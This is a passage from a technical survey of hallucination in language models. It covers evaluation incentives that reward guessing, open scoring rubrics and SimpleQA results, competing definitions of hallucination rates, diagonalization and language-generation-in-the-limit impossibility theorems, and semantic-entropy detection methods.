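A general version of this result covers multiple-choice questions with C options, one correct answer and no option to abstain. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given design can reach, with any threshold. Then

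err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

For the trigram model, C = 2 and opt = ½, which again gives ½. Modern models have a milder version of this problem when they count the letters in a word, because they process text as tokens instead of letters.

### Hallucination is not inevitable

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They reject the reading of Theorem 3 as a proof that language models must hallucinate, although the theorem applies to every training algorithm.

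The simplest model with an error rate of zero is one that always abstains. It is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. In the Lindqvist example, it abstains 100% of the time, compared with 10% for the training text, and the resulting δ of 0.9 cancels the rest of the bound.

A more useful counterexample is a model that memorises every birthday in the training data and abstains on all the others. It also never makes an error. Its δ is roughly equal to the singleton rate, 0.20, because it abstains on prompts that the training text would often answer. This makes the lower bound of 0.18 − δ slightly negative. So when the training data leave many prompts unanswered, a model cannot be both calibrated in this sense and free of errors. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved chatbot should therefore be poorly calibrated.

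Adding many "I don't know" responses to the training data would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns to match how often those responses appear rather than to abstain when it lacks the answer. If 10% of the birthday questions in the data are answered with "I don't know", the model will abstain at the same rate and make up dates for most of the other birthdays it has never seen.

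Later training can break this pattern, but Kalai and colleagues think the way benchmarks score answers has kept it from doing so fully.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If a model's best guess is right with probability q, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0. So abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, however unsure the model is. A model that guesses random dates for 3,650 unknown birthdays will average ten correct answers and 3,640 false ones, and will score ten points more than if it had abstained every time.

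Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini had the higher accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt asked for a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower score had been due to abstaining.

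Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a hallucination, because its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors.

Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports a calibration error, based on the confidence a model states for each answer. This can't replace a hallucination rate, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, the best possible score.

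Better models won't completely remove the incentive to guess. Some questions have no answer the model could find, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. Accuracy therefore can't reach 100%, and guessing on those questions still carries no penalty.

### Setting a price for errors

An old remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess that is right with probability q then earns, on average,

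q − L(1 − q)

This is positive only if q(1 + L) > L, so a model should answer only if

q > t = L / (1 + L)

With no penalty, t = 0 and every guess is worthwhile. Guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9. Giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentives, because shifting and rescaling one set of scores produces the other.

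The right penalty for an error depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They therefore propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, the prompt can specify that the model loses 3 points for each error, or that it earns 75% credit for abstaining. A good model would then answer more or fewer questions depending on the scoring rule, as students do in exams.

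### The SimpleQA experiment

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues asked whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a simple way of reducing hallucination, which uses consistency as a rough measure of uncertainty. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains.

They tried the method on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models then at or near the frontier. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the consistency check, then with it.

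| Model | Hidden rubric, L = 0 | Hidden rubric, L = 1 | Stated rubric, L = 0 | Stated rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

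The first column is ordinary accuracy, and subtracting the second column from it gives the share of wrong answers. The check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% of questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. It also reduced the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it improved every score under the stated rubrics.

The improvement in the third column is weak evidence about hallucination. With no penalty, the prompt instructs the model never to abstain, so the consistency check can't work as before. The experimenters replaced it with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The column therefore shows that choosing between two attempts raises accuracy a little.

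The second column shows that a penalty favours the check even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. Stating the penalty also helps. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating that there was no penalty raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, presumably because it abstained less.

The models didn't respond nearly enough, though. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by outputting "I don't know" every time. The experiment only scored existing models, so it can't show whether training against open rubrics would make a model hallucinate less.

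Another difficulty is that real users hardly ever state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot what PGGB stands for doesn't add that a wrong answer would do three times as much harm as a right one would do good. The model has to infer the stakes, and a test with a hidden rubric could measure how well it does so, if the examiner chose sensible penalties for each question. Open rubrics test whether a model can follow a stated threshold, so developers still have to decide what it should do without one. The scheme also has no category for "I would guess 3 May", which is neither a plain answer nor an abstention.

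### What the error rate is a fraction of

When models can abstain, there are several reasonable ways to calculate a hallucination rate from the same results. The table shows the resulting rates for the two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, with the original hidden rubric.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 56.5% | 78.9% |
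| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |

The first is the error rate in the theorems. The second is probably the most useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they've just received. The third is the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

Recent results from AA-Omniscience show how misleading it would be to read the third as the first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, gave a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort, against 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort.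 GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark, so it must have been wrong on far fewer than 59% of the questions.

The next table converts some of these rates into shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures, again taking the net score as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

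| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, although it gives fewer wrong answers. A model's rate can rise because it has learned something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to abstain on, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate is now 10/20, or 50%.

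Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis' figure of 50% for the same model comes from a different test, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but a reader who saw only the words "hallucination rate" would think it did.

The choice of denominator also affects what a benchmark rewards. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its overall Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination". If the latter is 1 minus the hallucination rate, a model with 79% correct answers, 12% wrong ones and 9% abstentions scores 7.9 + 2.1 = 10.0 points. If it then replaces more than half of its abstentions with correct answers, giving 84% correct, 12% wrong and 4% abstentions, its score falls to 8.4 + 1.25 = 9.65 points. The net score, which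 Artificial Analysis also publishes, doesn't have this flaw, because each extra correct answer raises it by the same amount.

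## Impossibility results from computability and from learning by example

Kalai and his co-authors prove lower bounds on a model's average error when the facts are random. Other theorists assume that the truth is as unfavourable to the model as possible. Their theorems give no error rates, but have led to the most sweeping claims about hallucination, including that nobody can ever eliminate it.

### A truth built to defeat every model on a list

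Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, replace the world with a function f, which gives exactly one correct output f(s) for every input string s. A language model h is also a function from strings to strings. It must be computable, meaning that a program can work out each output in finite time. Training turns the model into a series of versions, h⁽⁰⁾, h⁽¹⁾, h⁽²⁾ and so on, one after each example. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every version gets at least one input wrong:

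for every j there is an s such that h⁽ʲ⁾(s) ≠ f(s)

The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose four models answer questions about how many ferries the fictional Norrby shipyard launched in each of four years.

| | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 | 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **3** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **1** | 3 | 1 |
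| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | **0** |
| Truth, f | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Adding 1 to each bold answer on the diagonal gives f. Model 0 is then wrong about 1950, model 1 about 1951, and so on. The same construction makes every model in an infinite list wrong about at least one question, as long as a program can generate the list, because there is always another question for the next model. The function f is also computable, because running model k on question k and adding 1 gives its value for that question.

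Since the training examples come from f, and f depends on the trained models, the construction looks circular. Xu and colleagues avoid this by putting all versions of all models in one list, where version j of model i gets the number

k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j

This number is never smaller than j, so a version trained on questions 0 to j − 1 is tested only on a question it hasn't trained on. If anything could be true, past examples don't determine the next answer. The theorem therefore has more to do with this old problem about induction than with computing power.

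Each model in the table still gets three answers out of four right. Choosing f so that its value for question k differs from the answers of models 0 through k produces more errors. Model 0 is then wrong on every question, model 1 on every question after the first, and every model on the list is wrong infinitely often.

### Why the theorem gives no error rate

The construction fixes the list of models first and then chooses the truth, f. The result fails in the opposite order because f is computable, so a program that computes it counts as a language model in this framework and makes no errors. That program isn't on the list. The theorem therefore rules out a model that would be right whatever the truth is, but it doesn't show that every model is wrong about the ferries that a real shipyard launched.

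Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. This follows only if a model is supposed to reproduce any computable function, a far stronger demand than answering the questions people ask. Other papers omit this condition. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that some queries will always make a model hallucinate, "no matter how large or how well-trained" it becomes. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, takes the theorem as a reason to aim at managing hallucinations instead of eliminating them. That advice may be sensible, but the diagonal argument gives it little support.

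*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the theorem to models that assign probabilities and to questions with several correct answers. Its proof makes every answer to question k correct except model k's most probable one. The result covers chatbots that sample their responses, but it relies on a very artificial definition of truth.

Xu and colleagues also list specific problems that models can't solve in the time available to them. One is to print every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, or over a million for n = 20, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with n can't finish the list when n is large. The unfinished list counts as a hallucination only because the definition covers any departure from f, even one that isn't a false claim.

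Other problems on the list are hard only if P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. One is deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Even if P ≠ NP, this implies only that a fast model fails on some formulas, possibly ones that nobody would ask about.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and even strengthen it. They allow each input s a set F₀(s) of acceptable outputs, and construct a single F₀ for which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. (No program can compute this truth, or that program would be a model without errors.) They then argue that the number of such inputs is the wrong thing to measure. If users' inputs S come from a distribution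 μ, what matters is

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S))

An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question i with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, so that half of all queries are question 0, a quarter are question 1, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 20 onwards makes infinitely many different errors, but fewer than one query in a million gets a wrong answer.

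Their main theorem is that some training method can, for any F₀ and μ and given enough data, push this probability below any tolerance, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. To calculate in advance how much data is enough, one also needs to know roughly how long users' inputs are.

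The proof uses rote memorisation. The model stores every training question with its answer and outputs an empty string for anything else. With enough data, it has seen nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask, but that amount is enormous. Suppose inputs use 26 letters and a space, and just over 99.5% of them have at most ten characters. For an error rate below 1% with 99% probability, the paper's formula gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ training examples. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no other method can avoid exponential growth in the number of examples in the worst case, because without assumptions about language, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another.

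They conclude that hallucinations in practice come from the data or the algorithm rather than from a limit in computability theory. This is a good reply to the diagonal argument, which applies equally to models that almost never err. But it doesn't help developers much, because nobody can collect the data that the theorem requires. Real models have to generalise from regularities in language and in the world, and neither theorem describes how well they can do this.

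### If the model may decline to answer

Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination because it differs from f(s), but they treat it as harmless in their discussion. If abstention is acceptable, the diagonal theorem no longer covers every model, because a model that abstains on everything outside its training data makes no errors, as in the birthday example.

They add that a model will still hallucinate under some f if it answers even one question outside its training data. This is correct for a single model, because one can choose f to contradict that answer, but for some lists of models no single f makes every model hallucinate. For example, model k on an infinite list could answer "k" to the question about 1950 and abstain on everything else. Whatever the true number of ferries is, one model on the list gives it and never makes an error. The argument does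 work if every model on the list answers infinitely many questions, because f can then contradict each model on a different question.

### Generating true claims without knowing which world is real

The diagonal argument places no restriction on what the truth could be. An older line of research studies what a learner can learn from examples when it is given a list of possible truths. E. Mark Gold started it in 1967 as a theory of how one might learn a language from its sentences. A "language" here is any set of strings, so it can be the set of all true statements in some possible world. Any statement outside the set is then a hallucination.

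An adversary secretly picks one language K from a list L₁, L₂, L₃, … and reveals its statements one at a time. The order is up to the adversary, but every statement in K must appear eventually. The learner receives no false statements and no feedback. There are two tasks:

- Identification: from some step on, the learner always names the correct language.
- Generation: from some step on, the learner always outputs a statement that is in K and that the adversary hasn't revealed.

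Suppose the statements have the form "The star was shining in year i", where i is any integer. In world Lᵢ, the star formed in year i and shines forever after. In one further world, Z, it shines in every year. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses the same family, with integers in place of the statements.

Generation is easy here. A learner that has seen years 12 and 30 can output year 31, which is true in every world that fits the examples.

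Identification is impossible, by an argument that goes back to Gold. The adversary reveals years 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses L₀. The learner must do so eventually, because otherwise it would fail in the world where the star formed in year 0. The adversary then reveals year −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses L₋₁, then reveals year −2, and so on. Every year eventually appears, so the true world is Z, but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

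Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that generation is always possible if every language on the list is infinite and the list is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered. This surprised researchers because identification fails for most interesting lists, including the list of "regular" languages, which are fairly simple by the standards of computer science.

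Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method generates from what they call critical languages. A language is critical at a given step if it fits the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also fits them. At step t, the method looks at the first t languages and generates from the last critical one. Generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples can fail. If the list begins with Z, no example ever contradicts it, and the learner may keep generating years before the star existed.

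Suppose the star formed in year 3 and the list runs Z, L₀, L₋₁, L₁, L₋₂, L₂, L₋₃, L₃ and so on. The learner outputs the year closest to 0 that it hasn't seen. At step 1 it considers only Z and outputs year 0. It outputs year 0 again at steps 2 and 3, year 1 at steps 4 and 5, and year 2 at steps 6 and 7. All seven statements are false. It reaches L₃ at step 8 and makes no errors from then on.

This works in general because, for each earlier language that doesn't contain K, the adversary eventually reveals a statement that eliminates it. K then becomes critical and stays critical. Any later critical language is a subset of K, so the learner can safely generate from that language too, without ever identifying K.

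The learner never finds out when its errors have stopped, and in general there is no limit on how long they take to stop. If the list of candidate languages is finite, the learner can generate correctly forever after a fixed number of distinct examples, which depends only on the list. Identifying the language has no such limit, even with two candidates. If one contains all strings and the other only strings of even length, no number of even-length examples rules out the first.

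In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) replace the adversary with random examples. They show that a training method exists for which the probability that the trained model can output anything false, or anything it has already seen, falls exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the unknown distribution, so a developer can't use the result to calculate how much data is enough.

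These results don't contradict the lower bounds of Kalai and Vempala, which assume that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. In the star family, the list provides a pattern: if the star was shining in year 30, it was also shining in year 31.

### Validity against breadth

The safest learner for the star family names only later years. If the star has always been shining, this learner leaves out infinitely many true statements. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) similarly describes the general method as beginning with invalid strings, refining its hallucinations, and settling on an ever smaller part of the language. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of narrowing "mode collapse".

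To study what a trained model could generate, Kalavasis and colleagues let the learner output a set of statements at each step. The model is consistent if this set eventually contains only unseen true statements, and it has breadth if the set eventually contains all of them. They proved that a model that generates text token by token can achieve both only if the languages are identifiable. They then extended the result to all kinds of model.

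The star example shows why. If the star formed in year 0, a model with both properties must at some point generate exactly the years from 0 onwards. The adversary can therefore repeat its earlier strategy. Each time, it waits until the model's range matches the latest candidate, then reveals one earlier year. The true world is again Z, and infinitely often the model cannot generate any year before the earliest one it has seen.

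Allowing the model to omit a finite number of true statements makes the task possible in some cases. Suppose a lighthouse shone every night from night 1 onwards, except perhaps one. A model can claim that it shone on every unseen night except the earliest. If night 40 was dark, the adversary eventually reveals nights 1 to 39, and from then on the model leaves out only night 40. If no night was dark, the model leaves out one true night at a time. Allowing finite omissions doesn't help with the star, where each wrong range omits infinitely many years, and Kalavasis and colleagues show that it doesn't help with the regular languages either.

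The lighthouse model's range also never stops changing if every night was lit, because the omitted night keeps changing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a model must eventually stop changing its range, even this weaker kind of breadth requires identifiable languages. This matters in practice because developers eventually stop training a model.

### Measuring how much the learner covers

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed a more forgiving measure in 2025. List the statements of K in some fixed order as k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and let O be the set of all true statements that the learner ever outputs. The lower density of O is

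lim inf |O ∩ {k₁, …, kₙ}| / n, as n → ∞

Lower density is the lowest level to which the covered share keeps returning as n grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method has a lower density of zero on some lists. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei's first algorithm guaranteed a lower density of at least 1/8. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that they have since raised this to 1/2 for every countable list. No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, because the learner may not repeat the adversary's examples, and the adversary can get to half of the statements first.

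The impossibility of full breadth still holds, because O collects everything the learner outputs over an infinite time, whereas breadth as Kalavasis and colleagues define it concerns what a model can generate at one stage of training. Density also depends on the order of the list, so someone has to decide which statements count as early or important.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, relax validity instead. The learner may make infinitely many errors, provided that their long-run rate is at most β:

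lim sup (false outputs in the first t steps) / t ≤ β, as t → ∞

For example, a learner that errs only at steps that are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) never stops hallucinating, but its error rate tends to zero. It makes 100 errors in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million.

Countable lists don't need this allowance, so the new results concern uncountable collections. For some of these, no learner can succeed with finitely many errors, but one can succeed with infinitely many errors at rate zero. For every β above zero, there is a collection for which β is the lowest achievable error rate. For the hardest collections, the adversary can prevent the learner from ever outputting a true statement. This would happen if the star could have shone in any infinite set of years, because the adversary could reveal only years that the learner hadn't already named.

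A higher error rate doesn't necessarily allow more breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection from which a learner can generate with finitely many errors but only at density zero, and allowing more errors doesn't improve the density it can guarantee.

They also point out a weakness in their error rate. A learner that keeps outputting one new false statement followed by 99 repeats of an old true one has an error rate of 1%, although nearly all of its distinct statements are false. They therefore prove similar results for learners that cannot repeat statements. Evaluators who count the claims in chatbot answers must also decide whether to count repeats.

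### Detecting hallucinations from correct examples

Even if a model can't avoid hallucinating, a separate program might be able to detect it. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that receives true statements from K, as before, and can check whether the model can output a given statement. Let G be the set of statements the model can output. At each step, the detector guesses whether G ⊆ K, meaning that the model never outputs a falsehood. From some step on, every guess must be correct. They prove that such a detector exists if and only if the languages on the list are identifiable.

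A model claims that the star was shining in every year, which is correct if the true world is Z and a hallucination otherwise. The adversary reveals years 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports a hallucination. The detector must eventually do so, because the star may have formed in year 0. The adversary then reveals year −1 and continues with later years until the next report, then does the same with year −2, and so on. Every year is eventually revealed, so the model was right, but the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

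The first half of the theorem's proof builds a detector from a method for identifying the languages, by comparing the current guess for K with the model's output on more and more statements. The second half uses a detector to identify K, by treating each language on the list as if it were a model. The examples eventually eliminate every language that is missing part of K, and the detector eventually flags every language that contains K and something more, so the first language to pass both tests is K.

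A detector does exist for the family that Karbasi and colleagues use to illustrate the impossibility, in which each language contains the multiples of some whole number. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number, so the languages are identifiable and, by the theorem, a detector exists.

The impossibility result also applies to a model's whole output, not to single claims. To judge whether the star was shining in year −5, a detector can answer "false" until the adversary reveals that year, and "true" afterwards. This meets the formal requirement because the answer is eventually right in every world, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a verdict before the year is revealed. A useful fact-checker can exist even where the theorem rules out a detector, because it can search for evidence and only needs to be right most of the time.

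Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable list. The adversary now goes through all statements and labels each one true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds that the model can output a statement labelled false. If the model can output any falsehood, the adversary eventually labels it. Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples also make consistency and breadth compatible. In the star family, a label showing that the star was not shining in year −1 and one true example from year 7 leave only eight possible worlds.

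Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited, because their detector only looks up labels and needs one for every possible statement. Until it reaches the model's first labelled error, it reports that the model never hallucinates. They leave open how many labels a reliable detector would need, whether it could work if some labels were wrong, and whether it could check that hallucinations are rare rather than absent.

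## Definitions based on the model's own uncertainty

Karbasi and colleagues' detector requires a stream of true statements to compare with a model's output. Many practical detectors instead ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to give arbitrary answers. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check on SimpleQA used this method with only two answers per question.

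### Entropy over meanings

The best-known measure of this disagreement is semantic entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, but if one applies it directly to strings of words, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. If P(c | x) is the probability that the answer to question x falls in group c, then

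SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), added up over all groups c

A group's probability is computed from the token probabilities of its answers. A discrete version instead uses the share of sampled answers that fall in the group, so it also works for models whose token probabilities aren't available.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times in which city Marta Lindqvist, the invented engineer, had her first job. Five answers mean Gothenburg, three mean Malmö and two mean Uppsala. Then

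SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Now suppose the question is when she won the Ekman Medal. The model has learned the wrong year from its training data and answers "1968" all ten times. There is only one group, with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is 0.

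All answers to a question share the same score. Lindqvist's first job was in Malmö, so 70% of the sampled answers are false. If it had been in Gothenburg, 50% would have been false, and the entropy would still be 1.03. A definition of hallucination based on this score needs a cut-off, and any cut-off below 1.03 flags the three correct answers along with the seven false ones. Entropies calculated token by token for a particular answer can also fail to distinguish correct answers from false ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs a model that chooses between a right and a wrong answer with equal probability at a single token and has no other randomness. The entropy at every step is then identical for both answers, so it can't be used to tell which one is right.

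Grouping answers by mutual entailment can also inflate the entropy when answers differ only in how specific they are. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers formed two groups and the entropy was misleadingly high.

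The order of the answers can also change the entropy, because the software compares each new answer with only one member of each group. Suppose the judge accepts answer A as equivalent to B, and B to C, but not A to C. Starting with A gives two groups and an entropy of 0.64, while starting with B gives one group and an entropy of 0. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) avoids this by letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

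### How well disagreement predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of 400 questions, ranging from trivia to school mathematics. For each question, they had each model generate ten varied answers to calculate entropy, and one answer with very little randomness, which they marked right or wrong. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5.

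Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over all 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

These models are now obsolete, and the answers of some later models vary much less. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that the entropy of chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 was zero for most questions, even questions with several valid answers. Such low entropy can also hurt detection on ordinary trivia. They measured how often semantic entropy correctly ranked two questions by how much the model knew about them. After chat tuning, this figure fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 14B, but rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.80 to 0.84.

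Different measures of uncertainty also disagree about which questions are uncertain. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared semantic entropy with Qwen2.5-32B's judgments of its own answers, taking the 10% of questions that each measure ranked as most uncertain. The overlap they report implies that only about 15% of the questions in one group were also in the other, compared with 10% expected by chance.

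### Several valid answers

A model's answers can vary because it is ignorant or because the question has several good answers. Statisticians call uncertainty due to ignorance epistemic, and uncertainty that belongs to the question itself aleatoric. Tomov and colleagues separate them with a standard identity. If p* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's,

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

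The cross-entropy on the left is the total uncertainty. H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) ln(p*(y)/p(y)), which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only if they match.

When exactly one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −ln p(right answer). In the example of Lindqvist's first job, no city has a probability above 0.5, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 whichever city is right. High entropy guarantees ignorance when a question has only one right answer, which explains why semantic entropy does well on trivia.

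The guarantee fails when several answers may be valid. Suppose the question is "Name a city where Lindqvist worked", and the model again gives the three cities probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the true distribution is the same, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the only right answer is Uppsala, which the model gives a probability of 0.2, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any model distribution over K answers, one possible true distribution gives zero epistemic uncertainty and another gives at least ln K. Therefore, no formula that uses only the model's distribution can distinguish ignorance from a question with many valid answers.

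To test this, they used how often each fact occurs in Wikipedia to estimate p* for two sets of questions. On one set, semantic entropy ranked questions correctly only 52% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance.

Epistemic uncertainty in this sense isn't the same as error, so that result is less damaging to hallucination detection than it looks. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", their p* is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but if it gives "Anna" a probability of 0.01, its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.89. It would have the same epistemic uncertainty if it gave the only right answer to a trivia question a probability of 0.41.

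*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this by marking any valid answer as correct. Each of its 539 question sets contains a version with one valid answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers. A perfect uncertainty ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

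| Measure and model | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, average of five models | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy, GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 |
| Stated confidence, GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Number of meanings, GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | 0.182 | 0.355 |
| Number of meanings, GPT-5.6 | 0.340 | −0.029 | 0.265 |
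| Stated confidence, GPT-5.6 | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 |

The tests on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 left out semantic entropy because token probabilities aren't available for these models, although the discrete version, which doesn't need them, could have been used. The closest substitute is the number of meanings, a count of the groups of answers that share a meaning. For GPT-5.6, it was no better than random on questions with several valid answers.

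Vague questions cause the opposite error. The models nearly always picked one interpretation and answered it consistently instead of asking for clarification, so their uncertainty looked low. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty, but its method needs training questions labelled as ambiguous.

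### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

In 2024 Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterated prompting to get around this problem. They ask the model a question, insert its answer into the prompt as a possible answer, and ask again. The inserted answer should not affect the response if the model has learned the facts, but otherwise the model may repeat it.

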